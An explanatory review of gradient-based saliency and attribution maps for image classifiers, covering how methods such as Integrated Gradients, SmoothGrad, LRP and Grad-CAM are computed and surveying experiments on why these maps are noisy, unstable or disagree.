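# Why gradient saliency maps are noisy and unstable, and the role of distracting features

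## What gradient attribution maps are and how they can be noisy or unstable

An attribution map gives each pixel of a picture a score for its effect on a chosen output of an image classifier. People usually view it as a heatmap over or beside the picture. A gradient attribution map takes its scores from the derivative of that output with respect to the pixels, which can be computed in a single backward pass through the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers and called the result a saliency map. Baehrens and colleagues had used derivatives in a similar way for Bayesian classifiers a few years earlier.

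Gradient attribution maps often look like scattered specks, they can shift when the image barely changes, and different methods can highlight different parts of the same image. These faults are well known, but researchers disagree about the cause. One proposal is that they come from distracting features, which are patterns that receive attribution even though they aren't evidence for the class. If so, removing these features should make the maps cleaner and steadier. Judging this proposal requires knowing how the maps are computed and which fault a given experiment measures.

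### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three brightness values per pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. The classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class it can recognise, written $S_c(x)$ for class $c$ and image $x$, and predicts the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. Attribution methods usually start from the score because a class's probability can rise even when its own score doesn't, if the scores of other classes fall.

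The work in between happens in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies numbers from the layer below by its weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. In a convolutional layer a unit sees only a small patch, and the same weights slide across the whole image. The sum then goes through an activation function. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, give the typical choice as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

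$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$$

A ReLU acts as a gate that passes the sum $z$ unchanged when $z$ is positive and sends zero to the next layer when $z$ is negative. Without these gates, a stack of weighted sums would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. A network of sums and gates is piecewise linear, which means the class score is a linear function of the pixels until a gate opens or shuts, when the slopes of that function can jump.

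### The saliency map, worked by hand

For a purely linear classifier, $S_c(x)=w_c^{T}x+b_c$, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Simonyan and colleagues carried this reading over to deep networks by replacing the network, close to a given image $x_0$, with its best linear approximation. The weights of that approximation are the gradient:

$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}$$

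Each entry of $w$ is the change in the class score per unit change in one pixel value. A colour pixel has three entries, and the saliency map keeps the largest of their absolute values.

The backward pass computes $w$ layer by layer, starting from the class score. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the gradient by the weights. At a ReLU, it passes the gradient on unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, and sets it to zero otherwise.

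A network with two grey pixels is small enough to do on paper. Let it have two hidden units and one class score:

$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2),\qquad B=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\qquad S=A+3B$$

For the image $x_1=0.51$, $x_2=0.50$, the sum inside $A$ is 1.52, so that gate is open. The sum inside $B$ is −0.01, so that gate is shut, and the class score is 1.52. In the backward pass, the path through $A$ contributes the slopes 2 and 1, and the path through $B$ contributes nothing. The saliency map is therefore (2, 1), with the left pixel twice as salient as the right.

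If the right pixel brightens from 0.50 to 0.52, the sum inside $B$ becomes +0.01 and its gate opens. The score moves only from 1.52 to 1.57, but the path through $B$ now adds 3 × (−1, 1) to the gradient, which becomes (−1, 4). The saliency map in absolute values is (1, 4), so the right pixel is now four times as salient as the left. A real classifier has a very large number of such gates.

Saliency maps of photographs carry information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues combined their maps with colour segmentation to draw boxes around objects, and used this method to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4% with five guesses per image, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but their network was trained only on image labels, without object positions.

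### The other methods

Later methods change parts of this recipe. Below, $x_i$ is one input value and $x'$ is a baseline (or reference) image, often black, that represents the absence of content.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. For the first two-pixel image, the products are 1.02 and 0.50, which add up to the score because this small network has no biases. A pixel with the value zero always gets zero attribution, so if black is zero, the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background.

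Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the image:

$$(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S_c(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions sum to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

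SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $\epsilon_k$ added to its pixels:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x}$$

The noise level that worked well was 10 to 20% of the pixel range, and more than about 50 copies made little visible difference.

Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced, changes the rule at the gates. If $g$ is the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above and $z$ is the sum that went into it on the way forward, the rule passes down

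$$g\cdot\mathbf{1}[z>0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[g>0]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The plain gradient has only the condition on $z$. The extra condition throws away every negative signal, and as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out, inputs that count against the class can then vanish from the map.

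Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts with the classifier's output as a stock of "relevance" and shares it out downward, each unit $j$ dividing its stock among its inputs in proportion to what they fed it:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}}R_j$$

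$a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016 that, for piecewise linear networks, the basic rule reduces to gradient times input when biases are counted in the denominator. Agreement between the two methods therefore doesn't independently confirm either one.

DeepLIFT, the subject of both Shrikumar papers, replaces slopes with ratios of finite differences from the reference:

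$$C_i=m_i\,(x_i-x'_i),\qquad m=\frac{\Delta\,\text{output}}{\Delta\,\text{input}}\ \text{at each ReLU}$$

DeepLIFT uses a chain rule to combine the ratios across layers, and the contributions $C_i$ sum to the change in output. For a single ReLU with a bias of −10 and a reference of zero, the output is zero just below $x=10$, and every method assigns $x$ a contribution of zero. At $x=10+\epsilon$, gradient times input jumps to $10+\epsilon$, while DeepLIFT gives $\epsilon$, which is the actual output.

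The method of *Grad-CAM* (2016) stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. That layer produces a set of small grids $A^k$, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids and keeps the positive part:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A^k\Big),\qquad \alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}$$

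with $Z$ the number of positions in a grid. Scaled up to the size of the photograph, the result is a set of soft blobs.

Shapley values come from game theory and need no gradient. If $v(T)$ is the score when only the inputs in the set $T$ are present, input $i$ out of $d$ receives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\not\ni i}\frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big]$$

This is the average amount that $i$ adds to the score, over all orders in which the inputs could be introduced. Computing the sum exactly means evaluating $2^d$ terms (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), so for images everyone approximates it.

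### Four faults that can occur separately

Complaints about saliency maps tend to run together four things: noise, instability, disagreement and unfaithfulness.

Noise is attribution scattered over pixels that seem to have no bearing on the prediction. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows typical examples from VGG-16, a standard classifier, whose plain gradient maps for a bowl of ramen and an octopus resemble the afterimage of a bright light. Noise is a judgement about how a map looks to a person. Suppose a linear classifier has learned large weights on a few hundred pixels spread across the image. Its gradient equals its weights, so its saliency map shows scattered specks, but the map describes the classifier exactly and is the same for every image.

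Instability is a large change in the map after a change that should not matter, such as a tiny perturbation of the image or a new random seed in training. For perturbations, a common measure is max-sensitivity, the farthest the map $\phi$ can move while the image $y$ stays within a distance $r$ of the original $x$:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

For the two-pixel network with $r=0.02$, the signed gradient can change by (−3, 3), a distance of about 4.2, although its own length is only about 2.2. Both maps are still correct, since each gives the network's exact slopes for any change too small to flip a gate. Similarly, an invisible edit to a photograph could move a neat patch in the map from a dog's head to its tail, with no specks before or after.

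Two attribution methods can give different maps for the same prediction. On a photograph of a dog with a book, which VGG-16 labelled "greyhound", the chapter *Saliency Maps* found that the plain gradient highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the book area. Two methods can disagree even when both are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, at $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, the input that sets the value along the whole path. Shapley values assign half to each, because the function stays at zero unless both inputs are raised. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". A single method can also give different answers when its baseline changes. For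 the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey calculate that Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0).

An attribution map is unfaithful if it fails to reflect what the model uses, whatever the map looks like. In the extreme case, a map with every pixel the same grey has no specks and a max-sensitivity of zero, but it is useless. An edge detector is more deceptive because it produces crisp outlines of the objects in a picture without using the classifier. The plain gradient can also be free of noise, stable and misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, and it stays zero for any small change in $x$, even though only the input could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

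Whether that last map is wrong depends on the question. A gradient of zero is the correct answer to what a small change in $x$ would do now, and the wrong answer to what produced the score. Measures of faithfulness have to settle on one such question. Infidelity, one of the standard ones, draws random perturbations $I$, uses the map to predict how much the score will drop when one subtracts $I$ from the image, and averages the squared error:

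$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{T}\phi-(S_c(x)-S_c(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The plain gradient gets a perfect score of zero when the perturbations are too small to flip any gates, but it may score badly when they are as large as the image itself.

Nobody has a correct map to compare with for real classifiers, so it is hard to tell noise from unfaithfulness. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), most of the high-gradient pixels for a photograph of a camera lay outside the camera. Either the network used those pixels, or the gradient misstated their importance. The researchers blacked out areas to the left of the camera and above it and recomputed the gradient, but most of the high-gradient pixels still lay outside the camera. Comparing maps with boxes that people have drawn around objects does not settle the question either, because this measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human expectations,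 and a classifier may legitimately use the background. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the attribution for a cabbage butterfly fell on the leaf as well as the butterfly.

### Where the faults matter

People mostly use the maps to check a classifier's reasons. Bach and colleagues intended their heatmaps for experts who want to verify a decision. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to classifiers of tissue images, with red for pixels in favour of a class and blue for pixels against it. Developers use the maps to look for shortcuts. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) note that most training photographs of cows show grassy fields, so a model may mistake a cow in a desert for a camel. In the user studies of *Grad-CAM*, maps helped untrained people tell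 a stronger network from a weaker one. A pathologist cannot read a noisy map, and has little reason to trust an unstable one that would have pointed at different cells had the scan been slightly brighter. An unfaithful map may be the most dangerous, because its appearance does not reveal the fault. Sarpong and Commey warn that a clinical system can produce explanations that are visually convincing but systematically misleading.

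### Candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for noisy and unstable maps, and more than one may apply to the same network.

- Abrupt gradient changes: the slopes of the class score may swing sharply over distances too small to see, as Smilkov and colleagues conjecture, so that the gradient at any single point is partly an accident of position.
- Saturation: where the class score has gone flat, the features that raised it get almost no gradient, and minor pixels dominate what remains.
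- Feature entanglement: if several unrelated features share the same units or directions inside a network, a gradient that flows back through one of them may also reach pixels that belong to the others.
- Real reliance on fine pixel patterns: the specks may be an accurate picture of a classifier that uses scattered pixels no person would choose.
- Distracting features: attribution may go to suppressors, unfiltered features or contextual distractors, three kinds of feature that can draw it without being evidence for the class.

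## Experiments that perturb the image slightly

To measure instability, researchers change an image slightly, without changing the classifier's prediction, then recompute the attribution map and compare it with the original. These experiments differ in how they choose the change, how strictly they keep the prediction fixed, and how they score the difference between the maps. These choices affect which attribution methods appear stable.

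### Scoring the difference between two maps

The local Lipschitz constant resembles max-sensitivity, but divides the movement of the map by the size of the step $\delta$:

$$\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) points out that this ratio may have no upper limit for gradient maps of ReLU networks. If an image lies right next to the point where a ReLU switches on or off, a tiny step makes the map jump by a fixed amount. Max-sensitivity stays finite, and people can estimate it by trying random perturbations and keeping the largest change. However, random trials can easily miss the worst perturbation when an image has 150,528 values to vary.

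Doubling every score in the maps doubles both measures, although the heatmaps look the same. Most image experiments therefore compare the order or the pattern of the scores. Spearman's rank correlation ranks all the pixels in each map and correlates the two sets of ranks. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a reversed order.

Top-$k$ overlap compares only the highest-scoring pixels. Suppose the top 1,000 pixels of the old map and the top 1,000 of the new map have 300 in common. The top-1000 intersection is 300/1,000, or 30%. The Jaccard overlap divides 300 by the number of distinct pixels in the two sets, 1,000 + 1,000 − 300 = 1,700, which gives about 0.18. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 image would share about 20 of their top 1,000 pixels by chance, so 30% is well above chance even though 700 pixels have dropped out.

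The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a window over two maps $a$ and $b$ and multiplies a comparison of their local means $\mu$ by a comparison of their local variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1}{\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{ab}+c_2}{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the divisions stable, and identical maps score 1.

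Scores that compare saliency maps, such as top-pixel overlap and rank correlation, can disagree. If a map of thin specks shifts one pixel sideways, it can lose all top-pixel overlap with the original while looking the same to a viewer. Rank correlation has a different weakness, because it gives the thousands of pixels with almost no attribution as much weight as the few bright ones.

### Random noise and deliberate searches

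In the best-known early experiment, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, 2017) computed plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT maps for 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional classifier, labelled correctly. In the simplest test, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by a fixed amount. When that amount was 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the old and new maps shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 most salient pixels, for all three methods.

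They also searched for perturbations of the same size that would change the saliency map the most. One search minimised the attribution of the original top pixels, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third raised the attribution in a region chosen in advance. None changed the predicted label or significantly changed the classifier's confidence. The first two were far more effective than random noise. In one example, the third moved the attribution for a trailer truck to a cloud above it. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three saliency methods to disturb, but the searches succeeded against it too.

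Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes to the image mostly left the overall shape of the saliency maps intact and disturbed them locally. A low overlap between the top 1000 pixels can therefore mean only that the highest-ranked pixels have moved within the same broad region.

### Whether the network changed too

The main objection to these experiments, which Ghorbani and colleagues raise themselves, is that a changed map may correctly reflect a change in the network's computation. Both saliency maps can give the exact slopes at their own images, as in the two-pixel network. In that case, the fragility is in the network rather than the saliency method.

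If the predicted label stays fixed, a change in the saliency map can't be due to explaining a different class, but the network may still have reached the label in a different way. Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* that networks contain redundant pathways to the same output and can switch between them when the image changes. If so, a map that stayed the same during such a switch would be unfaithful. Their workshop paper argues this mostly on conceptual grounds and gives little data on how often networks switch pathways.

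One response is relative stability, proposed in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), which compares the change in the map with the change in the model's behaviour. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) summarises versions that use the pixels, the internal activations or the class scores. When the comparison uses activations, a map scores badly if it changes a lot while they barely change, but not if it changes along with them. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) instead compares maps on inputs that the model itself treats as similar. The same ambiguity arises when a map changes after further training, so *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that any claim of stability must name the attribution method.

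The objection seems right about what the plain gradient computes, but it doesn't help a pathologist decide which cells to examine.

### A shift that the network cancels exactly

An experiment by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, removes the ambiguity by keeping the computation fixed. They added a constant $m$ to every input and adjusted the biases in the first layer to cancel it:

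$$b_2=b_1-w^Tm$$

The sum entering each first-layer unit is then the same as before, and so is everything after it.

In the two-pixel network, the first image was (0.51, 0.50), and the open unit computed $2x_1+x_2=1.52$. Subtracting 1 from both pixels gives (−0.49, −0.50), and adding 3 to that unit's bias brings the sum back to 1.52. The other unit depends only on the difference between the pixels, so it needs no correction. The gradient is still (2, 1), but gradient times input changes from (1.02, 0.50) to (−0.98, −0.50), so two pixels that counted in favour of the class now appear to count against it.

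Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] for a three-layer network that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps before and after the shift. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gave different maps. Whether SmoothGrad's maps changed depended on the method it averaged.

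The shift left the network's computation unchanged, so the methods that failed probably did so because the shift changed what they compared the image with. Zero meant black in the original range and white in the new one, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline compared the digit with a black image in the first network and a white image in the second. When Kindermans and colleagues used the darkest pixel value as the baseline in both networks, the maps agreed. This fix works only for uniform shifts. When they instead added a checkerboard pattern and again cancelled it in the biases, the checkerboard appeared in the maps for every Integrated Gradients baseline they tried.

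The experiment therefore exposes a dependence on arbitrary reference points. It can't explain the specks in plain gradient maps, because the plain gradient passed.

### Steering a map towards a chosen picture

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, left the network alone and held its output much more tightly than Ghorbani and colleagues had. They picked two photographs at random, took the attribution map of one as the target $\phi^{t}$, and looked for a slightly altered version $x'$ of the other that minimised

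$$\|\phi(x')-\phi^{t}\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2$$

Here $g$ is the vector of the network's outputs for all classes. The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second penalises changes in $g$, with weight $\gamma$.

They ran the search with VGG-16 on 100 ImageNet images for each of six methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution, a variant of backpropagation that uses patterns learned from data. For all six, the new maps closely resembled the targets while the images looked almost unchanged. In one example, the map of a dog photograph came to look like the map of a cat photograph. No classification changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. They got comparable results with three other convolutional networks.

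The map can therefore change greatly even when the probability of every class barely changes. The original objection still applies to the plain gradient, though, because the altered image really does have the slopes shown in the map. Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this instability to the strong curvature of the surfaces on which the network's output is constant.

Dombrowski and colleagues recovered something close to the original map from the manipulated image by replacing the ReLU gates with a gradual curve when computing the map. SmoothGrad had a similar effect. Both kinds of smoothed map remained considerably harder to manipulate even when the search targeted them directly.

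A more stable map could in principle be less faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* warns that reducing sensitivity too far leads towards an uninformative constant map, but it also proves that smoothing a map lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed. They instead see a tension between describing the classifier at one image and describing its average behaviour in the neighbourhood of that image.

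### Rotation, noise and compression

Most images that reach a classifier have not been attacked, so recent work also tests ordinary disturbances. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) describes a benchmark, FASS, that covers about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO. Each image was rotated by 15 degrees, shifted sideways by 20 pixels, brightened by half, given added noise or heavily compressed as a JPEG. The study tested three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. FASS discards every pair of original and altered images for which the top predicted class differs.

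The benchmark covers four attribution methods. Besides Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, it includes GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients, and LIME, which hides patches of the image and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. The composite score is the plain average of SSIM, Jaccard overlap of the top 100 entries, and rank correlation $\rho$ rescaled as $(\rho+1)/2$.

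The rescaling makes the results look more stable than they are, because two unrelated rankings score 0.5. Integrated Gradients scores 0.603 on ImageNet after rescaling, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.21. The table converts the ImageNet scores back to correlations, and the Jaccard scores to the approximate number of top-100 entries that the two maps share.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Shared entries in top 100 | Composite |
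|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 48 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 11 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 7 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 13 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM also came first on the other two datasets and with every network. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse grid, typically 7 by 7, keeps small disturbances from affecting the ranking. On a 224-pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Much of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come from its low resolution, and the comparison doesn't show whether Integrated Gradients would do as badly with its maps averaged over squares of the same size. LIME is also at a disadvantage because it samples patches at random and can give different maps for the same unchanged image.

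The attribution method affected the composite score more than the network did. Averaged over the datasets, Grad-CAM scored 0.21 higher than Integrated Gradients, while switching networks changed a given method's score by at most 0.09. This suggests that the attribution method contributes a good deal to the instability, although Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients also describe the network at different levels of detail.

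Several parts of the benchmark call for caution. Predictions stayed the same in 34.5% of cases on average under noise and 30.9% under rotation, but in only 1.0% under JPEG compression, 0.8% under brightening and 0.1% under sideways movement. The reported rates also conflict, because the average for ImageNet is 63.3%, but averaging the highest rate given for each perturbation on any dataset yields only 40.8%. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not fine-tune the networks for CIFAR-10 or COCO, so the ImageNet results are the most informative.

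They also conclude that geometric changes disturb maps more than changes of light or noise, with composite scores of 0.497 and 0.557 respectively. They acknowledge that this mainly compares rotation with noise, because so few pairs survived the other changes. The scoring formulas compare the two maps position by position without first rotating the second map back into alignment, so a map that rotated perfectly with the object would still lose points.

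### Why worst-case and natural changes give different rankings

Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues compared adversarial and natural perturbations of medical images in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*. They tested ten attribution methods on eight networks with skin, retina and chest images. Their adversarial search, run on 100 images per method, minimised the attribution of the pixels that originally ranked highest, while keeping the predicted label and changing no pixel value by more than 2 steps out of 255. For natural perturbations, they applied JPEG compression, lower contrast and speckle noise to the full test sets.

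They added a score called convolution density agreement, meant to tolerate small displacements. Each map is averaged over 3 by 3 neighbourhoods and rescaled to sum to 1. The score is then 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, between the two maps. The table gives this score and SSIM for skin images and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

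| Perturbation | SmoothGrad: agreement | SmoothGrad: SSIM | Grad-CAM++: agreement | Grad-CAM++: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Lower contrast | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

SmoothGrad was steadier than Grad-CAM++ against the search, but Grad-CAM++ was steadier against both natural disturbances. The ranking reverses because SmoothGrad's scores hardly differ between the rows, while Grad-CAM++ does much better under the natural disturbances than under the search. The reversal also appeared on DenseNet-121, but on VGG-16 SmoothGrad kept the higher SSIM even under JPEG compression, at 0.82 against 0.69.

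The comparison is slightly uneven because Repetto and colleagues included images in the natural tests regardless of whether the prediction changed. JPEG compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the skin images from 0.91 to 0.77, so some of those maps are for a different class than the original. Lowering the contrast is a cleaner test because accuracy stayed at 0.90, and Grad-CAM++ had its largest lead in that test.

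The reversal may occur because an adversarial search coordinates its changes across the whole image to exploit one method's weaknesses. A coarse grid protects little against thousands of small changes that all push its cells the same way. SmoothGrad may be harder to attack because a single perturbation has to shift the slopes at most of the noisy copies together. Compression and contrast changes aren't aimed at any method, so their effects can largely cancel within a coarse cell while remaining visible in a pixel-level map. Repetto and colleagues did not test this explanation.

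Repetto and colleagues' agreement score may also overstate how similar noisy maps are. For the plain gradient on ResNet-50 under attack, agreement was 0.75 but SSIM was only 0.29. They take this as a sign that the overall structure survived. But two unrelated maps that both scatter specks evenly over an image will also look fairly similar after local averaging. The 0.75 is hard to interpret without the score for unrelated maps as a reference.

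### Guarantees for individual pixels

An attack that fails doesn't prove that a map is stable, because a better search might succeed. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore looked for guarantees. Their procedure first reduces the map to two values, with 1 for pixels in the top $K$% and 0 for the rest. It then adds Gaussian noise to the image 100 times and recomputes the two-valued map each time. A pixel counts as certified if it falls on the same side with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, as estimated from these samples. Otherwise the procedure abstains. For a certified pixel, the outcome provably stays the same for every perturbation smaller than

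$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, $R$ is 0.10. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, because it rests on samples.

That radius of 0.10 is small. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) gives the example that a perturbation of size 1.0 could change 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps each. A perturbation of size 0.10 could change them by less than one step each. The random test of Ghorbani and colleagues uses changes of 8 steps, which amount to a perturbation of size 12 when applied to every value in a 224 by 224 colour image.

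Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. For maps computed at the pixels, the steadiest method was RISE, which hides random parts of the image many times and averages the effects on the output. LRP came second. The other backpropagation methods, including the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, had almost no certified pixels. LRP's advantage presumably comes from the modified rules people use in practice, because the basic LRP rule is equivalent to gradient times input, which also scored near zero.

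A score near zero doesn't mean that a perturbation of size 0.10 would scramble the map, because a pixel fails if its status varies too much under the procedure's noise, which has a standard deviation of about 38 brightness steps per value. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed, two-valued map, not the original. The choice of $K$ also matters. If $K$ is 5% and the map were reshuffled completely at random each time, each pixel would still usually fall in the bottom 95%, so the procedure could certify nearly all pixels as unimportant.

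Anani and colleagues tested whether steady maps were also informative by arranging four photographs of different classes in a grid and measuring how much of the certified attribution for one class fell on the photograph of that class. At the pixel level, the plain gradient did best among the backpropagation methods, although it had hardly any certified pixels. When they computed the maps at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged them, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation became the steadiest methods on ResNet-18 because they produced almost the same grid pattern every time. Their attribution fell on the right photograph no more often than it would by chance.

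Anani and colleagues also deleted the pixels certified as important and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell. At the pixel level, LRP and RISE produced the steepest falls, which suggests that their steady pixels mattered to the prediction. But deleting the uninformative grid patterns from the last layer also caused steep falls, probably because removing pixels in a grid damages the image wherever the object is.

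## Comparisons across methods, settings and training runs

Attribution maps for the same image and prediction can also differ between methods, between settings of one method, and between networks that differ only in their training seed. Some of these differences come from the method, for example from random sampling. Others arise because the maps measure different things or the networks differ, and then both maps may be right.

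### Different methods, same prediction

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), an early systematic study of disagreement between attribution methods, began with interviews of 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used these methods in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They mostly looked at the top 5 to 10 features, their order and their signs. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

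Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest is the top-$k$ intersection, which they applied to two methods instead of two images. They compared six methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists online. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. But a loan application has far fewer features than a photograph has pixels, so the interviews provide little evidence about how much image maps differ.

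One reply is that methods which answer different questions should give different answers, and the interviewees partly agreed. All but one said that the raw values from different methods aren't comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, divides up the predicted probability. They still expected the same features to rank highest. But the top features can differ even when both methods are correct, as with Integrated Gradients and Shapley values on $\min(x_1,x_2)$. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) adds that an input can contain several distinct sets of information, each enough to establish the class.

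The reply seems right, but it only helps a user who can state which question each method answers. It is also not a defense of a method that does well on one network and badly on another.

That second problem appears in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark of 13 methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. One network was ResNet-50, and the other seven were vision transformers and related models, which cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between distant patches. The table compares ResNet-50 with EfficientViT-B2, which uses a "linear" form of attention that needs less computation. The first localisation score is how often the brightest pixel of the map falls inside a box around the object. The second is the share of all attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline.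 VarGrad resembles SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean.

| Method | Peak in box, ResNet-50 | Peak in box, EfficientViT-B2 | Share on object, ResNet-50 | Share on object, EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
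| Random map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Rankings by the box score correlated at only 0.35 on average between pairs of networks, and at 0.17 between these two. Grad-CAM scored below a random guess on EfficientViT-B2. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads the last layer's activity so evenly over the image that Grad-CAM's weighted sum peaks in the wrong place. If so, the low score results from the combination of method and network. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't fully separate the effects of design and size.

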